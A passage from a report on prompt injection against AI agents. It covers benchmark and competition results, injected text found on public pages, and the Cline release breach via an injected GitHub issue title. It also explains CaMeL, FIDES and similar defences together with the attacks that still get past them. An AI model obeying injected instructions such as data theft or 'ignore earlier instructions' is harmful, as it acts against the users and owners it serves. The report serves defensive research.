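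The emails, documents and tutorials make a fairer comparison, because the researchers used the same ten disguises and five goals in each, and OpenClaw labelled all three as tool results. GLM-5 still obeyed 25 of the 50 attacks in documents, three in emails and none in tutorials. The user's request may explain part of the difference. The document was a to-do list, and the user asked the agent to complete the items in order, so a malicious item looked like part of the job. But the user also asked the agent to follow the steps in the tutorial, and only Gemini 3.1 Pro obeyed any of the attacks there.

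The attacks through code packages hardly depended on the model following instructions, because the harmful code ran when the agent installed or loaded the package, and the model did not have to read it. Opus 4.6 avoided harm in two of the four cases, but four cases are too few to show how well it would usually do.

The researchers then reran the attacks on GPT-5.3-Codex with a filter on incoming text and a program that checked each tool call before it ran. None succeeded, whereas 46 had succeeded before against the same model. In a separate set of ordinary tasks, the program blocked one of 899 tool calls and sent eight to a person for review. But the researchers had written the program's rules with these attacks in mind, and they didn't test attackers who adapted to the defence.

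Commercial products have also done badly in such tests. Priyadarshini (2026), in *Yet another research breaks the hype bubble for AI browsers*, reports that researchers found four of seven popular AI browsers vulnerable to attacks that tricked the agent into handing over personal data. This count doesn't show how often the attacks worked, but the tests covered the browser, the agent and their safeguards together, as a customer would use them.

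Test results for a whole system can go out of date even if its model stays the same. Zhao and colleagues tested a March 2026 version of OpenClaw with its default setting, which lets anyone in a group address the agent. A new release could change the label on group messages, and an owner could change the setting in a minute. Either change might stop most of the attacks that succeeded against Opus 4.6, since 15 of the 18 came through group chats.

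## What have real attackers done with prompt injection?

Researchers or paid testers carried out nearly every attack described so far. It is harder to find out what criminals have done. Hostile text on a public page doesn't show that any agent read it. Records from a deployed agent can show that the text reached a target, but proof of harm usually must come from the victim, and few victims have published accounts.

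### Injected text on public pages

Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched 1.2 billion web addresses for 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injection. The addresses came from an October 2025 snapshot of Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. The researchers reviewed the matches to exclude tutorials and news articles about the subject, and confirmed injections on 9,676 pages, or about one address in 124,000. The true number is higher, because a keyword search misses attackers who avoid stock phrases. The researchers also used two search engines for internet servers, which brought the total to 15,387 injections.

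Site operators had put in 78% of these injections. More than half were meant to disrupt AI systems, typically by telling them to ignore their instructions and return random numbers. Thousands were meant to keep scrapers away from personal or copyrighted material, or to expose bots by making them include a telltale phrase. Only 13 were aimed at confidential data, nine at a system prompt and four at other secrets. When Khodayari and colleagues tested such injections on 13 models, small models reading plain text followed them up to 8% of the time. The rate was between 0.2% and 1.1% when the input preserved the page's structure.

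Google searched the same archive for well-known phrases, had its Gemini model judge the intent of each match, and checked the results by hand. It reported on its security blog that malicious injections rose 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google gave no counts, so the rise could mean 32 extra pages or 3,200. The archive's monthly snapshots also vary between two and three billion pages, which could produce a rise of that size unless Google adjusted for it.

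Google found mostly pranks, self-promotion and attempts to deter AI agents. The few attempts at data theft were crude, and Google saw no significant use of the methods researchers published in 2025. The archive omits most social media and anything behind a login. Google also has a commercial interest in the subject because it sells AI products, and its post ends by describing its own defences.

Security companies describe more alarming cases. *Fooling AI Agents*, published in March 2026 by Unit 42, the research arm of Palo Alto Networks, presents 12 short cases from the company's monitoring data and a longer study of a scam advertisement. In one of the 12, the attacker instructed agents to send $5,000 through PayPal. The advertisement, for "military glasses", contained 24 attempts to make an AI reviewer approve it. Unit 42 knew of no case in which such an attack had fooled an ad checker in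 real use.

Unit 42 concluded that attackers are actively using prompt injection, but it rated the severity of each case by the action requested in the injected text because it had little information about which payloads work. An instruction for an AI to delete its database therefore counts as critical, even if it is only a short hidden comment. The most common aim was to make a model produce irrelevant output (28.6%), followed by destroying data (14.2%). Unit 42 published these percentages without totals, in an article that also promotes Palo Alto Networks' products.

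*10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild*, from the security company Forcepoint, adds ten examples aimed at fraud, destroying data and stealing access keys. Neither Google nor Forcepoint found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns, according to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*, but Forcepoint found the same templates on several sites, which it took as a sign of organised tooling.

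### What reached working agents

The BrowseSafe++ collection is better evidence of what agents encounter, because it comes from pages a browser agent read while working for users. The pages date from September 2025 to September 2026. Some of the researchers work at Perplexity, which makes the AI browser Comet.

Chen and colleagues had three language models vote on whether each of 1,092,957 distinct candidate pages contained an operative injection, meaning an instruction meant to redirect an agent from its task. By that vote, 58,036 of the pages (5.3%) did.

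That percentage covers only candidates that the agent's classifier or a search for suspicious text patterns had already picked out, not the whole web or even all the pages this agent read. The researchers also took at most 3,000 pattern matches a day. As a share of everything the agent read, the figure would be far smaller. "Operative" describes what the text was for, not whether it worked, and the original injections succeeded on at most 4% of tasks when the researchers replayed them.

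After further checks, 32,187 of these pages remained. The published breakdown also includes 6,488 pages from an earlier benchmark that did not use live attacks.

| What the injection sought | Pages | Share | Minimum from live pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised action | 16,707 | 43.2% | 10,219 |
| Disruption of the task | 12,995 | 33.6% | 6,507 |
| Exfiltration | 6,887 | 17.8% | 399 |
| Misinformation | 1,209 | 3.1% | 0 |
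| Lasting change to stored data or settings | 734 | 1.9% | 0 |
| Spreading to other systems | 143 | 0.4% | 0 |

The last column is calculated as if all 6,488 older pages had the goal in that row. The true numbers from live pages are probably much higher, but the published totals show only that there were at least 399 live attempts at exfiltration.

Attackers stated their demand openly in about 96% of the injections. They tried to give the agent a new role in a quarter of them, used a chain of several steps in 22%, and told the agent to ignore earlier instructions in 11%. Most of the injections were in ordinary paragraphs, user posts and shared documents. By contrast, about 70% of the injections that Khodayari and colleagues found were in parts of a page that browsers don't display, such as headers and comments. They searched each server's raw response, which may include text that an agent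 never receives.

In about a quarter of the BrowseSafe++ cases, the injection shared no language with the page and was usually in English. This is consistent with people copying stock payloads. The models voted on what the text was meant to do, not on who wrote it, so some of the injections may have come from users or researchers testing the agent.

Check Point Research's *AI Security Report 2026* (2026) found that detections of long malicious payloads rose about fivefold between March and May 2026, approaching 1% of observed prompts, while the rate for short payloads stayed broadly stable. The data come from the AI security business of Check Point, the research group's parent company. Check Point Research considers the rise consistent with growth in indirect prompt injection, because long inputs more often contain web pages, documents and tool results.

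The figures don't count indirect injections separately, and the report gives no sample size. A detector that wrongly flagged 1% of harmless long prompts would produce a similar rate even if there were no attacks. Check Point sells protection against these attacks. Its promotional page, *The data and trends shaping the 2026 AI threat landscape*, goes further than the report by stating that indirect prompt injections specifically "rose fivefold".

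The report also describes ordinary businesses using prompt injection. Microsoft found 50 cases, from 31 companies, of instructions hidden in "Summarize with AI" links. Clicking a link added a note to the assistant's memory to treat the company as a trusted source. The companies were trying to influence the assistant's later recommendations.

### The Cline release

A documented security breach in 2026 involved Cline, an open-source coding agent with millions of installations. In December 2025, its developers set up Claude to sort bug reports posted on GitHub. Anyone with a GitHub account could post one, and Claude could run commands on the machine that processed the reports.

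The security researcher Adnan Khan (2026) explains in *Clinejection* that the software inserted each report's title directly into Claude's prompt. This put a stranger's words among Cline's own instructions. When Khan tested a planted title on a copy of the project, Claude obeyed it every time, though he doesn't say how many times he tried. The model was Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant of the 13 models in the Gray Swan competition.

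The machine had no permission to change Cline's code, but it shared a cache, a store of reusable files, with the job that published Cline's nightly releases. An attacker could fill the cache with junk until GitHub deleted the legitimate files, then put altered files in their place. When the nightly job loaded those files, the attacker's code could steal the tokens the job used to publish new versions.

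Khan reported the flaw on 1 January 2026, received no useful reply, and published his findings on 9 February. According to Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026), the company removed the vulnerable job within 30 minutes but deleted the wrong token when it replaced its credentials. On 17 February, someone used the still-active token to publish an altered version of Cline's command-line tool. Anyone who installed it also got OpenClaw, a legitimate agent they had not asked for.

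The altered version was available for about eight hours. LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) quotes an estimate of about 4,000 downloads. Cline says the release contained no malicious code and nobody accessed user data, so the harm was that users received an unwanted program and Cline lost control of a release.

The intruder used an exposed token and probably got it through prompt injection. Cline's post-mortem gives the injection flaw as the explanation, but it describes what an attacker could have done and doesn't identify the bug report that contained the injection. Khan found signs of tampering with the cache between 31 January and 3 February. He wrote that it was unclear whether the attacker had got in through the bug reports, but that this was "the most obvious path".

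*Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* states more definitely that the attacker found Khan's test on GitHub before Khan had published his findings, and used the same prompt injection against the live project. The signs of tampering support this account, because an outsider has to run code inside one of the project's automated jobs before they can alter the cache. The bug-report agent gave every GitHub user a way to run such code.

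### Other attacks on AI tools

Several other attacks involved AI tools but did not depend on prompt injection. The table compares the Cline case with four that Check Point Research describes.

| Incident | What the attackers did | Role of prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Cline | Published an altered release with an exposed token | Probable cause |
| GlassWorm | Hid malware in developer extensions and copied it into MCP packages in more than 150 repositories | None reported |
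| Mexican government breach | Used a coding agent to help break into several agencies | None reported; the attackers jailbroke their own agent |
| ShadowRay 2.0 | Took over unsecured computing clusters to mine cryptocurrency | None reported |
| Bissa Scanner | Stole logins for AI services from more than 30,000 exposed files | None reported |

GlassWorm used invisible characters to hide program code from human reviewers, and it spread through packages made for agents. These features make it easy to mistake for prompt injection, but the malware didn't need a model to follow instructions. The Mexican case wasn't prompt injection either, because the attackers were instructing their own agent through a configuration file that it read at the start of every session.

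### Why are there so few documented losses?

One explanation is that attackers can make money more easily by exploiting ordinary software flaws. Google argues that attackers weigh costs against benefits, and that prompt injection used to be difficult and unreliable, with hijacked systems often unable to carry out harmful actions. According to Check Point Research, a single flaw in Ollama, a program for running models, left about 300,000 servers exposed to theft of prompts and access keys. An attacker who can steal keys this way has little reason to try to get them through prompt injection.

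The poor quality of the injected text on public pages supports this explanation. Published research describes much better attacks, and the scans should have found more of them if skilled criminals were using them widely. But a thief who wanted one company's files would probably send an email or share a document, and Common Crawl contains neither. At least 5,598 of the live injections in BrowseSafe++ were in messages or shared documents.

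The other explanation is that successful attacks go unnoticed, and the Cline case shows how easily. Khan, an outsider, noticed the signs of tampering. On 10 February he forwarded Cline an anonymous message from someone who claimed to hold working credentials. Cline replied the next day that it had revoked them all and that its audit had found no unauthorised releases. It discovered its mistake only after the intruder published a release that installed a conspicuous program. Someone whose assistant leaked a few private emails would be much less likely to find out than Cline, whose project had automated jobs that anyone could inspect.

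Minor successes have probably gone unreported. If the injections on the 58,036 BrowseSafe++ pages had worked as often as they did in the replay tests, roughly 300 to 2,300 would have succeeded. The real number may be lower, because the agent's classifier had flagged many of these pages, and the tests used different models and tasks. Many of the successes would have caused nothing worse than a wrong answer, which a user might mistake for an ordinary model error.

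Attackers' access to easier methods explains the lack of large campaigns better than a failure to detect them does, since large campaigns would leave traces on many pages and affect many victims. This explanation is less certain for careful thefts from single companies, which could be rare or merely hidden. Google expects attacks to become more common and more sophisticated as agents gain access to more valuable systems and criminals use AI to automate their work. The companies that run agents can best measure successful attacks, because they can check which tool calls an agent made after it read a flagged page.

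## Can an application stay safe when its model has been fooled?

A developer can assume that the model will sometimes obey a hostile email and build the application so that little harm follows. Ordinary code in the harness then controls what the email can influence. This code needs only a record of where each piece of text came from, which the harness can keep, so unlike a detector it doesn't have to recognise an attack.

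Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) argue in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* that once an agent has read untrusted input, it must be impossible for that input to trigger an action with harmful side effects. They doubt that general-purpose agents built on current language models can offer reliable guarantees, so they recommend agents that can do less. Security engineers call untrusted data, and anything computed from it, "tainted".

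### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

The simplest design leaves out something the attacker needs. Willison uses the term "lethal trifecta" for three capabilities that together let an attacker steal data: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate externally. The mail assistant has all three once it can read and send mail. Users who connect tools from several sources through MCP can create the trifecta by accident, and Willison advises them to avoid the combination entirely.

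Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) builds on this idea. In any one session, an agent may have at most two of these properties:

- it processes untrustworthy inputs;
- it has access to sensitive systems or private data;
- it can change state or communicate externally.

If an agent needs all three, someone or something must supervise it, such as a person who approves its actions. Meta applies the rule to an email assistant like the one in this report's running example. The developer could let it read mail only from trusted senders, keep it away from real private data, or require a person to check new mail before it goes to an untrusted recipient. Trusting senders is risky because a worm like the one Greshake's team demonstrated would arrive from a friend's account.

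The two rules give different answers for an assistant that can read and delete mail but can't send anything out. It lacks part of the trifecta, so a stranger can't use it to steal messages. But deleting an email changes state, so the assistant has all three of Meta's properties, and a hostile email could make it delete a message about a deadline. Willison's test covers only data theft, while Meta's also covers sabotage. Meta's rule also allows an agent's permissions to change during a session. For example, an agent could browse the web, then open internal files after the harness has switched off its outside communication.

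Neither rule prevents a false summary, and Meta lists misinformation among the outcomes its rule doesn't address. Both rules are also awkward for a mail assistant, which needs all three capabilities to do its full job. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to keep the capabilities and control how data moves between them.

### Two models instead of one

In April 2023, Willison proposed dividing the agent's work between two language models. The privileged model receives the user's request and can call tools, but never reads untrusted text. The quarantined model reads untrusted text but has no tools. An ordinary program, the orchestrator, runs the tools and passes values between the models as named variables.

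Suppose the owner asks for a summary of the latest email to go to her manager. The privileged model requests the email, and the orchestrator stores it under a name such as EMAIL. The privileged model then has the quarantined model summarise EMAIL, and the orchestrator stores the result as SUMMARY. The privileged model requests that SUMMARY be sent to the manager, without seeing the text. An instruction in the email to forward password resets may fool the quarantined model, but that model can only write a bad summary.

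The attacker can still change the data in an action the user requested. The manager might receive a summary containing a false payment request that appears to come from the owner. If the recipient's address also came from the email, the attacker could choose who received the message. According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), Debenedetti and colleagues introduced CaMeL in 2025 to close this gap.

### How CaMeL handles one request

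CaMeL keeps the two models and adds an interpreter, a program that runs code step by step. This interpreter also tracks where each value came from. For example, if the owner asks an assistant to "send the report to the address in the meeting notes", the interpreter records that the address came from the notes.

The privileged model sees only this request and the descriptions of the available tools. Before anything reads the notes, it writes a plan in a restricted version of the programming language Python. In simplified form, the plan might be:

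```
notes = read_file("meeting notes")
address = quarantined_model("Find the email address", notes)
report = read_file("report")
send_email(to=address, attachment=report)
```

The interpreter runs the first line and labels the notes with their sources and who may read them. On the second line, the quarantined model reads the notes and returns an address, which inherits their labels. If a stranger has added an instruction to the notes to send the payroll file too, the file isn't sent, because the plan has no such step and the quarantined model can't add one.

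A better attack replaces the address in the notes with the attacker's own. The plan is unchanged, and the quarantined model has correctly found an email address. But before the interpreter sends the email, it runs a policy, a short function that a developer wrote for this tool. The policy might require that every recipient be allowed to read the attachment. If only the owner's team may read it, the attacker's address fails the check. According to *PolicySniff* (2026), CaMeL can then require confirmation before sending the data.

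The policy doesn't check whether the address is the one the owner meant. If the notes contain the real address of a new client who isn't on the list of readers, sending the report there also violates the policy. If the report is public, the policy allows it to be sent to the attacker, which leaks nothing secret but still sends the owner's message to the wrong person. An attacker who is a permitted reader, such as a colleague, can also redirect the report to themselves.

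### FIDES and planning in steps

CaMeL's privileged model has to write its whole plan in advance. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes Microsoft's FIDES, which lets the model plan one step at a time and see results that come from trusted sources. FIDES gives each value a confidentiality label, which can list its permitted readers, and an integrity label, which marks it as trusted or untrusted.

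Labels combine when values do. If *R*(*x*) is the set of people who may read document *x*, then a text based on both *x* and *y* has the readers

*R*(*x*) ∩ *R*(*y*).

If Ana and Ben can read one document, and Ben and Carla can read another, a summary of both may go only to Ben. For integrity, a text is untrusted if any of its sources is untrusted.

When a tool returns untrusted data, FIDES hides it in a variable and shows the planning model only the variable's name. The model can open the variable, but FIDES then treats the conversation as untrusted, and a policy blocks consequential tool calls that come from it. A separate policy stops data from going to anyone not permitted to read it.

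A developer can set different requirements for different parts of a call. For example, an email's recipient might have to come from a trusted source, but its body may contain untrusted text. Under that policy, if strangers could edit the meeting notes, FIDES would refuse to send the report to any address taken from them, whether it was the correct address or an attacker's.

FIDES also has a method for tasks whose next step depends on untrusted text. The owner might ask the assistant to check her last three emails and create a calendar event if one of them requests a meeting. The planning model can ask a quarantined model a yes-or-no question, and software prevents any other answer. After a "yes", the quarantined model extracts the details into a variable that goes straight to the calendar tool. An attacker can still cause a false "yes" and put a meeting in the calendar, but can't use a one-bit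 answer to request a different action.

### Other design patterns

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe six patterns, including the dual-model design and CaMeL's approach of writing a program first. The table shows which attacks each pattern still allows before a developer adds labels or policies.

| Pattern | How the application works | What hostile text can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model chooses from a fixed list of actions and never sees their results | Nothing through those results |
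| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its tool calls before reading outside data | Change the contents of a planned call |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Get its own document misclassified |
| Dual model | A model without tools reads untrusted text for a model with tools | Distort the text or values it returns |
| Code, then execute | The model writes a program before any model reads untrusted data | Change values that the program uses |
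| Context minimisation | The application removes the user's prompt before the model writes its reply | Influence the initial request, but not the wording of the reply |

A developer can choose a pattern to suit the job. If a company wants an agent to find this month's invoices and email them to the accounts department, a separate model instance can check whether each file is an invoice. An attacker can still get a hostile file sent to accounts, but that file can't affect how the agent treats any other file.

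Beurer-Kellner and colleagues judge that an email and calendar assistant should rarely need untrusted data to choose or order its actions, so planning them in advance would take away little of its usefulness. The remaining danger is greatest when the owner asks for a reply to the attacker's own email. Hidden text in that email could make the assistant look up more private information and encode it in the reply with invisible characters. The assistant would still search, write and send as planned, and the owner could read the draft without noticing anything wrong. CaMeL's reader labels could catch this, provided that the private information keeps its labels in the draft.

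### Checks on outgoing web addresses

A developer can also guard a single route through which data could leak, such as web addresses, without redesigning the whole agent. Willison (2023) reported an early example in *OpenAI Begins Tackling ChatGPT Data Leak Vulnerability*, where ChatGPT checked an image's address before displaying the image.

OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) describes a stricter check. A separate web crawler, with no access to users' conversations, records addresses it finds on public pages. ChatGPT may open an address automatically only if the crawler has already recorded that exact address. If an injected instruction makes the model add a user's salary to an address, the crawler is very unlikely to have recorded the result. ChatGPT then looks for another source or warns the user that the link may contain information from the conversation.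 OpenAI uses the same mechanism, called Safe Url, for bookmarks in its Atlas browser and searches in Deep Research.

OpenAI considered a list of trusted sites insufficient because many legitimate sites redirect visitors elsewhere. EchoLeak had exploited this kind of weakness by sending stolen data through an approved Microsoft service. A strict list would also produce many warnings, and users might learn to click through them.

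The check protects only against leaks through the address itself. It doesn't make a page's contents trustworthy, and an agent's choice among known addresses can still leak information, as in Radware's ZombieAgent attack. Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper* suggests stopping an agent from opening the same address twice in a session. An attacker who uses one address per letter would then need extra addresses for repeated letters, but could still leak a limited amount of data. According to the same post, the check also helps only in features whose developers have used it.

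### Results on AgentDojo

Most tests of these designs use AgentDojo. The version that most 2026 tests use has 97 ordinary tasks and 35 attacker goals across four simulated environments. Pairing each task with every goal in the same environment gives 949 cases. In each case, programs check whether the application completed the user's task and whether it carried out the attacker's goal.

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES, running on OpenAI's 2024 model GPT-4o, against a fixed attack. After they removed cases that AgentDojo had misjudged, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent and 21 against FIDES with its policies switched off. With policies on, no attacks succeeded against either agent. The policies provided the security, and the rest of FIDES helped the agent complete more tasks with the policies on. The table shows task completion without attacks.

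| Environment | Ordinary agent, no policies | Ordinary agent, with policies | FIDES, with policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

FIDES did worse than the ordinary agent on the travel tasks because GPT-4o often misused the variables. With o1, an early reasoning model, FIDES completed 68% of those tasks.

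The zero is less impressive than it looks, because Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if at least one AgentDojo attack used it. A developer labelling a real mailbox doesn't know in advance which fields attacks will use. The attack also didn't adapt to the defence.

*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested ten defences on five models with adaptive attacks, using the banking, Slack and travel environments. A language model wrote six new injections for each target, with only each injection's success rate as feedback. With GPT-4o-mini, attacks succeeded 52.4% of the time without a defence and 28.0% against the detector PIGuard. They succeeded 7.7% of the time against Progent, which restricts an agent's tool calls, and 6.4% against DRIFT, which combines restrictions with a language-model judge.

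CaMeL was the most secure. No attack succeeded in banking or Slack on any of the five models. Some succeeded in travel, including 5.0% of the fixed attacks on GPT-5.4-mini. Costa's team examined apparent successes in travel against a similar design and found no real breaches, so these attacks may have changed only the agent's text. Six injections per target is few compared with the 800 queries that Nasr's team allowed. More attempts might find better wording, but wording alone can't add a step to CaMeL's plan.

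CaMeL also reduced the number of completed tasks the most on four of the five models. Claude Haiku 4.5 completed 40 of 57 tasks without a defence and 23 with CaMeL. DeepSeek V4 Flash fell from 51 to 22. In Slack, Haiku went from 20 of 21 tasks to 5, while in travel it completed 11 of 20 either way. Costa's team classified 43% of the Slack tasks as dependent on data that the agent reads, compared with 10% in travel, which probably explains much of the difference. But Haiku lost 15 Slack tasks, and only nine of the 21 are in that category, so it must also have failed at tasks that it could have completed with a good plan.

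ROPE, a newer system, checks whether sensitive values in a tool call can be traced to the user. It lowered task completion by at most seven percentage points on the three models in the main comparison, but by about 16 points on DeepSeek V4 Flash, which completed 42 of 57 tasks instead of 51. With ROPE in place, adaptive attacks on GPT-4o-mini succeeded about 4% of the time. This still seems a good compromise, though Ma and colleagues, who tested ROPE, include some of its developers.

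### When one agent gives orders to another

Many products now use a main agent that delegates work to specialised ones. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues found in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) that protecting each agent with CaMeL doesn't protect the whole system. In their demonstration, a user asked the system to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague, Julie, on Slack. The main agent got the data from a database agent and had a quarantined model summarise it. It then asked a notification agent to send Julie the summary, which it included in the same message.

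The database contained an instruction to email the data to an outside address, and this instruction remained in the summary. The notification agent treated the whole message as its user's request, so its privileged model read the instruction and added an email to its plan. No agent had broken CaMeL's rules, but the tainted text became trusted when it passed from one agent to the next. The researchers call this failure boundary laundering.

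Multi-CaMeL gives agents separate channels for instructions and data. The main agent can tell the notification agent to send "the provided content" to "the recipient", but must pass both values as variables that the privileged model can't read. The interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output.

The researchers tested this on a version of AgentDojo with several agents. The next table gives attack success rates for three of their five models and the average for all five.

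| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL on each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average of five models | 12.9% | 0.2% | 0.0% |

The GPT-5.5 row shows how weak AgentDojo's fixed attacks have become, since adaptive attacks broke the same model on most tasks in the BrowseSafe-Adapt test. CaMeL also ran without any data policies, so its results measure only whether attackers could add actions to a plan.

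### Less structured environments

Designs such as CaMeL work best when tool calls have clear meanings. A call to send an email has a recipient and a body, and a policy can check both. An agent that operates a computer through its screen clicks at a pair of coordinates, and the coordinates alone don't show whether the click will open a menu or delete a file.

*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapts CaMeL to computer use. The planning model never sees the screen, so it has to prepare for many possibilities, such as a cookie notice or a browser that is already open. Its plans averaged 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with about 5 and 4 in AgentDojo. On OSWorld, a benchmark of realistic computer tasks, the design kept at most 57% of the performance of leading models.

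It was also vulnerable to an attack that Foerster and colleagues call branch steering, in which the attacker adds nothing to the plan but influences which of its existing branches the agent follows. For example, an advertisement can imitate a cookie notice. The quarantined model then reports a cookie notice, and the agent follows the plan's branch for dismissing one, clicks the advertisement and lands on the attacker's site.

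Shell commands, the text commands that control a computer, cause similar problems. *INFUSE* (2026) tested a simplified gate based on CaMeL's principle and found no measurable improvement in security. The gate checked commands against a policy written from the user's request, but it left out CaMeL's interpreter and quarantined model. The result applies only to that adaptation, but it shows that a developer can't expect CaMeL's results from a partial copy.

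*Only What You've Signed up For* (2026) reports better results for another design, CoDA, which kept the success rate of adaptive attacks at 0% across AgentDojo. CoDA had an ideal policy for each task, so the test shows that it enforces correct policies well, but a developer would still have to produce them.

### What the guarantees cover

CaMeL guarantees that untrusted text can't add a tool call to the plan. With suitable policies, it also prevents calls that would send data to someone who isn't allowed to read it. Both guarantees hold no matter how persuasive the text is or how many times an attacker tries. They depend on a trustworthy request, correct labels and policies, and an interpreter without relevant bugs.

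A false summary breaks neither guarantee. If one of three emails is hostile, instructions in it could make the quarantined model return an empty summary, and the assistant would deliver it as planned. FIDES has the same limit unless its policy also requires the text itself to be trusted, which would rule out summarizing emails from strangers.

An attacker can also put a wrong value into a permitted field. *ToolFence* (2026) calls this within-tool hijacking, because the agent uses the right tool with a harmful argument. For example, if an attacker alters the account number on an invoice, an agent following its plan will pay the account listed there unless a policy compares the payee with a trusted record.

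Policies can be wrong. A policy that lets an assistant send anything to colleagues would also let it send them a false instruction that claims to come from the owner. *SoK* (2026) warns that data flows can cause harm in combination even when each one satisfies a policy.

Information can also leak without being copied. A plan might open one web page if a private document mentions redundancies and another if it doesn't. Neither address contains private text, but the owner of the pages learns whether the document mentions redundancies. In CaMeL's strict mode, actions inside such a branch inherit the condition's labels. Peters-Gill's team reports that other researchers found dependencies that CaMeL's interpreter misses, particularly when a program skips a branch. FIDES deliberately excludes these indirect leaks from its guarantee. Preventing them all would mean blocking almost every publicly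 visible action after the agent had read something private.

No data policy would have stopped the forged click in Claude for Chrome either, because the harness itself treated the click as the user's request.

### The usability objection

The main objection to these designs is that they prevent agents from doing much of what people want them to do. In one AgentDojo task, the agent must carry out everything on a to-do list at a web address. CaMeL can't write the plan because it can't read the list. A developer could pass the list to the privileged model as a new request, but this boundary laundering would let anyone who can edit the list give the agent orders. Installing software from a README presents the same problem.

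Part of the loss in task completion comes from the models' difficulty in writing plans, and this part is shrinking. On AssetOpsBench, a test of industrial maintenance tasks, adding CaMeL to each agent reduced task completion by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Multi-CaMeL reduced it by less than one further point for those two. Better documentation also helps, because a privileged model has to write code that handles a tool's output before seeing any. Peters-Gill and colleagues therefore had to add a description of each tool's output format.

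Better models won't eliminate the remaining failures. Most occurred because the need for another step became clear only after the agent read a result, when its plan was already fixed. FIDES can complete some of these tasks with restricted answers, but only if the developer can list the possible next steps in advance.

Another reply is that the lost tasks are often the most dangerous. Ma's team divided AgentDojo's tasks by how much the user had specified. With PIGuard protecting GPT-4o-mini, adaptive attacks succeeded in 17.3% of cases when the user had specified the action and all its details, and in 54.2% when the user had left the choice of action to outside text. An agent that refuses the second type of task is less useful, but detectors protect those tasks poorly.

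This argument is most convincing for a mail assistant. Its owner mostly asks for summaries, searches and replies, and a model can plan these without reading a stranger's email first. The argument is much less convincing for coding agents, which have to read files, run programs and respond to errors whose contents nobody can predict.

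## What should developers assume, and what should they do?

A developer has to set an agent's permissions before knowing what attacks it will face or how its next model will respond to them. It is safest to base those permissions on assumptions that still hold if the model does worse than its published results.

### Four working assumptions

**Some injections will succeed.** No leading model has resisted every attack in the published tests. David C advises developers to be wary of any vendor that claims to "stop" prompt injection. Developers therefore have to plan for what happens after the model follows an injected instruction.

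**A success rate published for one application doesn't apply to another.** The email assistant that withstood 6,000 attacks in June used Claude Opus 4.6 and the OpenClaw harness (Willison, 2026, *What happened after 2,000 people tried to hack my AI assistant*). When Zhao's team tested the same model and harness, the agent obeyed all 15 attacks that arrived through a group chat. The June assistant also had written rules against revealing credentials or running commands because of an email, and another developer's assistant may not have such rules.

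**Fetched content and tool descriptions are untrusted, even if they come through a trusted service.** The harness can confirm that an email came from the mail server, but not that its writer is honest. The same is true of shared documents, stored memories and messages from other agents. A tool's description can also change after the user has approved it. In the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), six government agencies from five countries warn that agents more often choose tools with persuasive descriptions, and recommend a standard format that avoids persuasive language.

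**An agent's permissions limit the harm an injection can do.** David C measures the impact of an injection by the worst an attacker could do with direct access to the agent's tools. Developers can work that out without predicting how an attack will be worded, but they have to include indirect access. For example, Cline's bug-report agent couldn't publish releases, but it shared a cache with a job that could.

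### What a rate of 0.2% means for 10,000 agents

Suppose 10,000 agents each read the same payload once, and each has a 0.2% chance of obeying it. The expected number of successes is

10,000 × 0.002 = 20.

If the agents respond independently, the number of successful attacks will usually be between 12 and 29, and the chance of none is about two in a billion. But many agents run on the same model, so they may fail together. In the extreme case, the payload has a 0.2% chance of working on all 10,000 agents and otherwise works on none. The average is still 20, but the developer faces a small chance of disaster. A switch that disables a tool for every customer at once would help in that case.

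The cost of those successes depends on what the agents may do, whether anyone notices in time, and whether the action can be undone. If *n* agents read the payload and each obeys with probability *p*, the expected loss is

*np*[*ch* + (1 − *c*)*H*],

where *c* is the share of successes that someone catches in time, *h* is the harm from each of those, and *H* is the harm from each of the others. The table applies this formula to a mail assistant with 20 expected successes. The dollar amounts and detection rates are invented.

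| What the assistant may do | Harm if missed | Harm if caught | Share caught | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Display a summary | $50 | $50 | 0% | $1,000 |
| Delete mail permanently | $2,000 | $2,000 | 90% | $40,000 |
| Move mail to a recoverable folder | $2,000 | $20 | 50% | $20,200 |
| Move mail to a recoverable folder | $2,000 | $20 | 90% | $4,360 |
| Send mail immediately | $10,000 | $10,000 | 90% | $200,000 |
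| Send mail after a delay | $10,000 | $20 | 90% | $20,360 |

In this example, detecting 90% of permanent deletions after they happen doesn't save any mail. If deleted mail goes to a recoverable folder instead, the same detection rate cuts the loss by about 90%, almost as much as using a model ten times as resistant to prompt injection.

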